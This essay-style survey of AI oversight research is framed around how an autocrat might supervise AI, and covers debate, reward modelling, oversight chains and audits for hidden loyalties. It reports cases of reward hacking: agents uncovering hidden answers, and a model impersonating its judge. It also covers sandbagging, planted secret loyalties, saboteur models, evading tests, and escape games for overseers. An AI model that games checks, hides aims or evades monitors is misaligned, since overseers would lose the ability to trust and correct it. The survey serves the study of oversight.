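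Suppose the question is whether a ministry's budget adds up, and working it out takes a billion small calculations. In a form of debate called cross-examination:

1. One AI system writes out every calculation and its result.
2. Its opponent either accepts the budget or points to one calculation that is wrong.
3. The judge checks that calculation and no others.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge of a debate needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where s is the number of elementary steps in the computation. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits, of which 30 identify the disputed step, one gives its claimed result and two give its inputs. A computation a thousand times larger needs only ten more bits. In principle, one person could therefore supervise a computation of almost any size.

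The proof assumes that a wrong answer always contains a wrong step that the judge can check, and that an honest opponent will find it. A budget has steps a judge can check, but a forecast that a province will stay calm may not. *AI safety via debate* warns that a debate follows one line of argument, while some judgements weigh many kinds of evidence together. It also warns that good arguments may use concepts the judge does not understand. The method also fails if the two systems work together to deceive the judge.

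Experiments with human judges have had modest success. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned side did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A ruler should therefore prefer two opposed AI advisers to one, as he might with ministers.

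Weaker AI models were less reliable judges of debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This is a problem for a ruler who wants AI to do the judging too. If he judges in person, each debate of up to 600 words takes him about three minutes. He may settle cases better this way, but he can settle no more of them a day than if he spent three minutes on each without a debate.

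Debaters can also win for bad reasons. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one side had a persuasive bias such as verbosity, and 119 of 188 judges chose that side. Another eight judges decided by looking for inconsistencies, and only two of them chose that side. Eight judges are too few to show that a ruler could train himself to resist such biases.

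### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also tested when an AI judge can benefit from debate. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which software could mark. The researchers compared these verdicts with those the judge gave after hearing only from the model that wrote the solution.

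The table shows the change in a 100-point score for how well the judge recognised both right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was right.

| Strong model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
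| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. The size of the gain also depended on the instructions, as the first pair's improvement fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

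Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, and a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. This would help a ruler, because one critique takes much less computation than a long debate. But the explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. A ruler would also struggle to find out which kind of pair he had. Elasky and colleagues could tell because software marked every solution, but he would have no comparable way to check a judgment about whether a general is loyal.

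*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that the best format depends on the judge. Having the two advisers work through their disagreement together, rather than argue, improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. All such experiments use weak models or uninformed people to simulate the gap between a person and a superhuman system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes simulating that gap as the core difficulty in designing these experiments.

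### Using AI to help people judge

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps a person as the judge but gives that person more and more help. A *reward model* is an AI model that learns to predict which outputs people will approve of, so that it can grade far more work than they can. The recursive version builds up from easy tasks to hard ones:

1. People grade simple work, such as summaries of provincial reports.
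2. A reward model learns from their grades, and developers use it to train AI assistants.
3. The assistants help people grade harder work, such as a plan for distributing grain.
4. Those grades train better assistants, which help with work that is harder still.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a related method that adds critiques of critiques, so the judge looks at the last round instead of the original work. Both methods depend on people judging better with AI help than without it.

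Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters and used the most common answer among three raters for each question. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a reason, or worked with Gemini, which split the question into parts and left the uncertain parts to them.

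Human raters and the AI model Sonnet were about equally accurate alone, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

The AI's help made raters worse at catching its mistakes. In every thousand questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Unaided raters answered about 127 of those correctly, while raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered about 71 correctly. On the questions Gemini got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they had its help. In one dataset, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

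Most of this damage does not show up in average accuracy, which was 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, because the help made people agree with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Choosing automatically between the human and AI answers did not help. Across 260 configurations, the best selection rule for each configuration averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The raters were not experts, but a ruler also lacks expertise in most of what his state does. The comparisons do not prove that the help caused the extra errors.

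In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked answers from a version of GPT-4. After researching the questions online, they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Reading arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

A ruler who asks an AI assistant whether to believe another AI system may therefore adopt the assistant's judgement instead of adding their own. Shi and colleagues suggest recording the person's own judgement before showing any advice, or giving the person evidence without a verdict. Either would take more of the ruler's time than accepting a recommendation.

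### Weak teachers and strong students

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the judgements of a weaker one. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 to study how people might train AI systems that know more than they do. The strong model may already have abilities that the weaker one lacks, and training on imperfect judgements may be enough to bring them out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that the strong model outperforms the weaker one, but that simple training does not recover the strong model's full ability.

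Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 70% after training on the teacher's answers but would have scored 80% after training on correct ones, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap, or 0.5. In real use, the weak teacher would be a person, who would still have to supply the answers for training.

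In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could improve the method itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

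A ruler would need fewer engineers to improve his oversight systems if this result carried over to other problems, but it only partly did. One of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences badly and that the method itself may still work at that scale.

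The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without learning from the teacher.
- On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answers the researchers had hidden.

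None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. People chose the problem, built the tests, gave each agent a direction to explore and noticed the cheating. If a ruler dismissed his engineers because the agents scored 0.97, he would lose the people who could tell him whether to believe the score.

### Written principles and the AI judge

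A ruler could also write his rules down once and let an AI judge apply them, so that his work would not grow with the number of cases. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, an AI model compares possible answers with the list, and developers train the system on its verdicts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes written principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

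A system trained against an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used problems with known answers so they could see when the judge was wrong, but did not give the judge those answers.

As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Without the known answers, the researchers would have seen only the rising approval, and a ruler who saw only such figures might conclude that his ministries were improving.

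The researchers reduced the problem through debate, adding a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Perfect marking would have raised the peak to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. However, without a word limit, the critic won almost every case by overwhelming the judge with text. The researchers had to set limits of up to 150 words, and they think debate training will likely lead the players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. They tested only mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong.

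Another way to limit an AI judge's mistakes is to use several overseers and adjust how much weight they get. In Overman and Bayati's system, an agent proposes actions, and weaker overseers score each one against a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system picks the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ,

where U is how good the agent considers the action, Δ is how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default, and λ is how cautious the system is. After each action, λ rises if the action broke a rule and falls slightly if it did not. If the ruler will tolerate violations in 5% of actions, one violation raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it.

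The rate of violations then settles at or below the target, even if the overseers are individually weak, as long as enough caution always leads back to a safe default. In one experiment, weaker overseers kept a stronger coding agent close to the chosen rate even though the agent was working against them. A ruler could use such a system to limit wrongful tax demands, because people who get one will complain. It would not protect him from a coup, because λ changes only after someone notices a violation, and he might not survive the first one.

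### Chains of overseers

A ruler may not be able to judge the most capable AI system himself, even with these methods. He could instead use *nested oversight*, in which he starts with a weaker system he trusts, uses it to check a somewhat stronger one, uses that to check one stronger still, and so on.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work by having AI models play against each other. One model was the overseer, and another tried to defeat it. They gave each model a separate rating in each role, as chess players have, so that

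chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers also compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using a public ranking of chatbots, to predict what would happen when the overseen system was much more capable.

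| Game | The overseer's task | Success when the overseen system is 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best number of steps in the chain. Debate's 51.7% success rate is much higher than the others, but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger.

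The side that gained more from greater capability varied by game. In debate and the war game, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing. In the code game, greater capability helped the attacker more. The models were also playing roles the researchers had assigned, and pretending to escape from a company is much easier than escaping. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a future system would behave, but the method can be used to work out when a chain of overseers is worth building.

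A chain of overseers works only if every step succeeds. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. But shorter steps are easier, because each overseer supervises a system only slightly more capable than itself.

The next table applies the formula to an example in which the final system is 800 points more capable than the one the ruler trusts. In the middle column, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable, and in the last column it has no advantage.

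| Steps in the chain | Whole chain succeeds, overseer has an advantage | Whole chain succeeds, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Four steps of oversight work much better than one when the overseer has an advantage, but eight work worse than four. Without that advantage, each extra step only adds another chance to fail. A longer chain would therefore help a ruler only if, between systems of equal ability, catching disloyalty is easier than hiding it.

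Real links may not fail independently. If all five overseers have the same blind spot, the chain could hold nearly 90% of the time, but when it failed, no sound overseer would be left to notice. The ruler also has to repeat the process whenever he adopts a stronger system. If he upgraded once a year, with a 1% chance of permanently losing control each time, he would have an 18% chance of losing control within twenty years. Some autocrats might accept those odds, given the risk from their generals, but nobody has shown that the chance of failure per upgrade could be as low as 1%.

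### Teams that lose the ruler's rules

Even a reliable top system would have to divide its work among many AI agents. In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested how dividing work affects whether agents follow rules of conduct. Their paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compares single agents with teams of agents built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten involved giving business advice in situations based on US enforcement cases, such as advising a bank that wants to increase its profits from loans. The other two involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

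Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than single agents did, but followed Anthropic's published rules of behaviour less closely. On the consulting tasks, teams scored 0.55 higher on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but most of the difference remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also gave the teams' proposals lower ethics scores, 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

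The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent split each task into parts, and the agents working on narrow parts, such as financial projections, seldom considered rules that their instructions did not repeat. Second, agents failed to correct one another. In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical objections by email, but their colleagues ignored these agents and then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and its reviewer approved it even though the reviewer had built a more balanced version.

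This is the kind of control loss Williamson described in human hierarchies, except that none of the agents gained anything by dropping the rules. A ruler might, for example, tell his top system to raise tax revenue by a tenth without provoking the border provinces, and the agent that sets taxes in one of those provinces might receive only the revenue target. AI supervisors can easily pass on a ruler's exact words, but these teams did not reliably do so. Adding reviewers did not fix the problem, and neither did changing the organisation's structure across 90 designs.

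Using a better model sometimes reduced the ethics penalty for working as a team. With Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The OpenAI models in the study mostly showed no gap, although one of them scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Developers may therefore be able to fix control loss among AI agents, but the news task shows that a ruler could not assume that well-behaved agents would make a well-behaved team. He would have to test whole organisations on the kinds of orders he intends to give.

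### What the ruler still has to supply

All of these methods reduce the amount of human judgement needed, but they need some to start with. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that a limited number of human judgements can guide the training of systems that do arbitrarily complex work. In its model, the debaters try to meet the standard set by those judgements, so if the judgements are wrong, debate will train the systems to meet the wrong standard.

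A ruler has one advantage over a democratic government, because he can set the standard without anyone else's agreement. His preference settles questions such as how harshly to punish smugglers, but not whether a harvest will fail or an army will fight. An AI judge that learns his mistaken beliefs about those things will repeat them in every ministry. The experiments avoided this problem by using questions whose answers someone already knew.

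The ruler also needs the first AI system in the chain to be honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies the unverified alignment of overseer AI systems as a core gap in research. If a technician has given the first overseer a hidden loyalty, even a sound method for extending trust along the chain may lead the ruler to trust disloyal systems. Using different models for the overseer and the system it oversees would make collusion between them harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends this partly because AI agents can exchange signals that an overseer does not see. But a ruler who buys the models from two companies still has to trust that the companies' engineers are not working together against him.

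*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The most accurate arrangement that Carro and colleagues tested with people was a panel of human judges whose votes counted in proportion to their confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges brought no significant improvement, even when the researchers added more judges. A ruler who wanted the same benefit would have to find several people whose judgement he trusted and let them outvote him.

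## Experiments on checking whom an AI system serves

Before a ruler replaces his lieutenants with AI, he needs to know that the AI serves him and not the people who trained, configured or tested it. If he cannot check this himself, he has to rely on an engineer or another AI system, and he then has just as much reason to ask whom that checker serves. He can end this series of checks only by judging something for himself, trusting someone without checking, or having checkers with opposing interests watch one another.

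Rulers had the same difficulty with bodyguards and spies, but they could appoint a brother or promote an officer who had already risked his life for them. A ruler can't judge an AI model by family ties or a war record, because the model is a file of billions of numbers, called *weights*.

### What a hidden loyalty is

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a model as having a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular actor without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Such loyalties vary in how often they operate and how much the model decides for itself. For example, a policing system might ignore one family's name but otherwise work normally, while an advisory system might treat every question as a possible chance to help the head of the company that built it.

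An open loyalty is easier to deal with than a secret one, because if a system's published rules tell it to obey the defence minister, the ruler can read them and object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to police open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical detection methods.

Favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. A ruler who found his system deferring to a general would have to work out whether anyone had intended it.

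*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models trained to have concealed loyalties that ordinary tests missed. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing whom the models favoured never uncovered the loyalty. Even when auditors knew whom to ask about, the best method worked at most 17% of the time. Checking the training data was more effective, but a ruler can do that only if the supplier hands over the data. These results suggest that a ruler, who usually has suspects in mind, would often be unable to confirm even a correct suspicion.

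### Teams that searched for a planted aim

In an *auditing game*, one team gives a model a hidden aim and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model exploited the biases of the reward models that grade AI answers, and hid this. Four human teams investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

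Four teams are too few to show how reliable such audits are. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a proper statistical test is nearly impossible. The shortage of experts also matters to a ruler, who in Emerson's terms depends most on people he cannot easily replace.

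Human auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could spot *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals how capable it is. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and, for comparison, a weaker model they knew to be harmless. They had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not retrain them.

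They classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, and cleared the other sandbagger. A ruler who followed their advice would have scrapped four systems and kept one that was deceiving him. The opposing team had given the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They got two of the five right, still worse than guessing. However, retraining a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. This method was less useful for detection because honest models sometimes improved too.

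So removing a hidden behaviour may be easier than finding out which systems have it. A ruler could retrain every system he buys without first deciding which to suspect. However, this experiment concerned hidden abilities, and its result may not apply to hidden loyalties. Whoever did the retraining could also add a loyalty of their own.

### AI auditors

AI auditors can repeat a game many times, since each run starts with no memory of the answer. When Anthropic gave AI agents the same game that Marks and colleagues had given people, a single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on tools for searching the training data and for interpreting the model's internal activity. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents,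 so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a foreign power, and not to confess it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

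The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models easiest to audit, but the tool helped little or not at all on the hardest. Some tools produced useful evidence but did not help, because the auditor seldom used them or could not tell the evidence from noise.

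AuditBench contains no innocent models, so it does not measure false accusations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ruler has 1,000 different systems, 50 of them disloyal, and an audit that flags 60% of the disloyal ones and 20% of the loyal ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal systems | 30 | 20 |
| Loyal systems | 190 | 760 |

A system that passes the audit has a 2.6% chance of being disloyal, compared with 5% before the audit. About six in seven flagged systems are loyal. The audit would help a ruler, but he would need much better evidence before giving a system command of his guards.

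In a January 2026 experiment, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, with summaries and scores. An Anthropic researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

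The AI auditor's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always identified the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two models left it out. Similarly, a local official may report a theft that nobody includes in the minister's briefing. The human auditor succeeded by reading the most suspicious conversations directly. This was possible partly because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal the sabotage, and some wrote openly of wanting to sabotage the company.

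### Reading a model or getting it to report on itself

Other methods are meant to describe in words what a model has learned or is computing. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it learned in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular use.

1. Researchers start with a base model and make hundreds of variants, each with a behaviour they know.
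2. They train one add-on, the adapter, so that any of these variants describes its own behaviour when asked.
3. They attach the same adapter to a new variant whose behaviour they do not know, and ask it what it has learned.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the new variant's weights as

θ = θ₀ + τ,

where θ₀ is the base model's weights and τ is the change made by fine-tuning. The adapter's job is to get the model to describe τ.

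An AI auditor using the adapter succeeded in 59% of attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. With the adapter, a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game revealed 16 of its 52 learned behaviours, compared with two without it, but it never stated the hidden aim behind them. A ruler might similarly learn that his system praises certain officers and delays certain reports without learning that it does both to serve the same general.

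The adapter is also less effective at exposing hidden behaviours that were in the base model before the researchers trained the adapter. The model reported these in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% for behaviours added by later fine-tuning. A ruler who buys a foreign base model and has his own staff fine-tune it could therefore check his staff's work more easily than the supplier's.

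*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. One AI model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information. AI auditors with this tool were better than those without it at finding the root cause of the misbehaviour in the 2025 game's model, even without access to its training data. The technology site Noqta reports that they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% without the tool.

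The descriptions sometimes include invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. It usually gets the theme right, but that would not help a ruler who needs to know which of his ministers a system serves.

The tool also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally registered that it was being tested but did not say so. A system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. To make tests harder to recognise, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code that a real deployment would use. Its test conversations then passed as real 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Whoever runs the ruler's systems would have to supply that material, and could leave out the parts that would lead a disloyal system to reveal itself.

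### What the audits required from people

Each of these methods relied on people whom a ruler would also have to find or do without.

| Method | Access it required | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Weights and training data, for the teams that succeeded | Four teams of investigators |
| UK sandbagging game | The models' internal activity, then permission to retrain them | 240 person-hours of auditing, an opposing team and a referee |
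| Search for saboteurs | The company's own models, auditing tool and working environment | Two hours from a specialist in such audits |
| Introspection adapter | Weights of the base model | Researchers who knew how each training variant behaved |
| Translating internal activity | The model's internal activity | Someone to recognise invented details |

These auditors did not face an uncooperative supplier. Forethought warns that outside auditors may not get enough access to a model's internals or training data, and may have weaker AI than the company they audit. If one company gets far ahead, it may be the only organisation able to vet its own systems. A ruler would then have to trust the supplier's word, much as the king in Weber's example had to rely on his officials.

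An autocrat can gain access to a domestic company's model by seizing its weights and threatening its engineers, but he would still need someone who could interpret what he had seized. If he bought access to a model run from data centres abroad, he could not seize its weights.

### Rival auditors, several suppliers and published rules

A ruler could hire two audit teams and reward whichever found more. To check whether either was competent, he could have a third team plant hidden aims in some models, as in the experiments. Each team in the UK game had three or four people, so three such teams and a referee would need ten to thirteen people. Those who planted the aims would be experts in making disloyal AI. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that companies may have to keep details of their audits secret if attackers could rehearse against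 them. If the ruler did the same, a few people would still know how his systems were tested, and so how to get past the tests.

A ruler who buys AI systems from several suppliers depends less on any one supplier. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a person who corrupts one company's models has probably not corrupted another's, so models from different companies can check each other's work. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of delivering a disloyal system. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least two systems are disloyal is only 2.8%, and those systems may serve rival parties. If the same spy service could get into all three companies at once, the risk could be as high as 10%.

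Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models in 2025, which provides some precedent for cross-checking. But honest models also disagree. Anthropic asked models from four companies more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts of values and found that each company's models had distinct priorities. If one system advised a ruler to pardon some rebels and another advised him to execute them, neither would necessarily be disloyal. He would need someone to interpret the disagreement or would have to settle it himself.

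The same tests found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in *model specifications*, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. A published specification gives auditors a standard, but an ambiguous one lets a disloyal system's choices pass as reasonable readings of the rules. A ruler could write a shorter one, such as "obey me in everything", but he would still need audits to check whether the system followed it. The system would also need a way to recognise his orders, and whoever maintained that mechanism could impersonate him.

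AI auditors would reduce the number of human experts the ruler needed, but they can have hidden loyalties too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI systems and the tools for evaluating them from different sources. Even a loyal auditor depends on whoever sets it up, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the context automated auditors receive can affect their results.

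Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, group the available defences into securing the computers used for training, checking the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use. They consider all four underdeveloped. Monitoring tries to block harmful actions as they occur, since nobody may ever be certain of a system's integrity. With monitoring, a ruler could use a system he did not fully trust, provided it could never act alone on anything that might remove him from power, but someone would have to decide which actions those were.

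### How small the trusted circle could be

The case for a very small circle depends on AI systems being copyable. A ruler with a thousand generals has to vet each one, but if he has a million agents that all run the same model, one good audit covers them all, provided simple software confirms that each copy is identical. A model that passed could then help to audit others. Once trained, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter also checks many variants of a base model.

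*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that the number of possible beneficiaries is limited. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, such as hostile heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if auditors include every technical insider. AI auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. Investigators who traced a planted loyalty to a culprit could also stop that person from trying again. A ruler with one reliable auditing system might therefore need only a few engineers, or perhaps none.

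But identical copies can behave differently, because each agent's instructions and tools also affect what it does. Someone who can change these could redirect a loyal model. The ruler would have to check them too, and they might differ between the tax office and the palace guard.

He would also have to repeat the audit whenever he replaced the model. If there is a 2% chance that someone plants a loyalty in any new version, and the audit catches 60% of planted loyalties, each replacement carries a 0.8% risk of an undetected one. With four replacements a year, he would have a 27% chance of adopting at least one disloyal version within ten years. He could keep an old, trusted version for his guards and use newer ones where betrayal would do less harm, but a rival with better AI might then defeat the guards.

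AI systems also increasingly help to build new models. Forethought warns that a disloyal system could pass its disloyalty on to its successors, while a loyal one could watch for tampering. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests monitoring what people tell the AI systems that carry out the training, since a plotter would have to order one of them to tamper with the model. Such monitoring would help a ruler most if only a few engineers could give these systems orders.

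One researcher caught all three saboteurs in two hours, so the final check might take little human time. Perhaps a ruler could do it himself, since recognising a written plan for sabotage takes little technical training. But that researcher regularly carried out such audits, and someone else had built the auditing tool and run the tests. A ruler who read the conversations alone would still have to trust the people or systems that chose them.

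## How people supervise AI agents at work

Most people who use AI agents at work only want to know whether the agent has done the job properly, whereas an auditor looks for betrayal. They choose how closely to watch, within the limits that products and employers set, so their habits show how much supervision they think is worth their time. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents leave detailed records and automated tests make mistakes unusually easy to find.

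### What developers check and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 used agents every day.

The developers did much of their supervision before an agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning along the way. Afterwards they reviewed the result, more carefully when more depended on it. One approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations.

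Agents produced more code than the developers could comfortably read, so they took shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of it.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

These shortcuts would be riskier for a ruler. Treating a plan as a record of the work is like believing a minister did everything he promised. A ruler who trusted agents on every unfamiliar subject would be trusting them with nearly everything his state does. One developer who had asked another team to set up an agent did not know which model it ran on. A ruler in that position would depend on the team, however carefully he checked the agent's work.

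Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of output, not as laziness. The developers they interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews are weak evidence of how people supervise longer ones.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Usage data cover far more people. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in early 2026, Anthropic examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the agent typically worked for 45 seconds at a time. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

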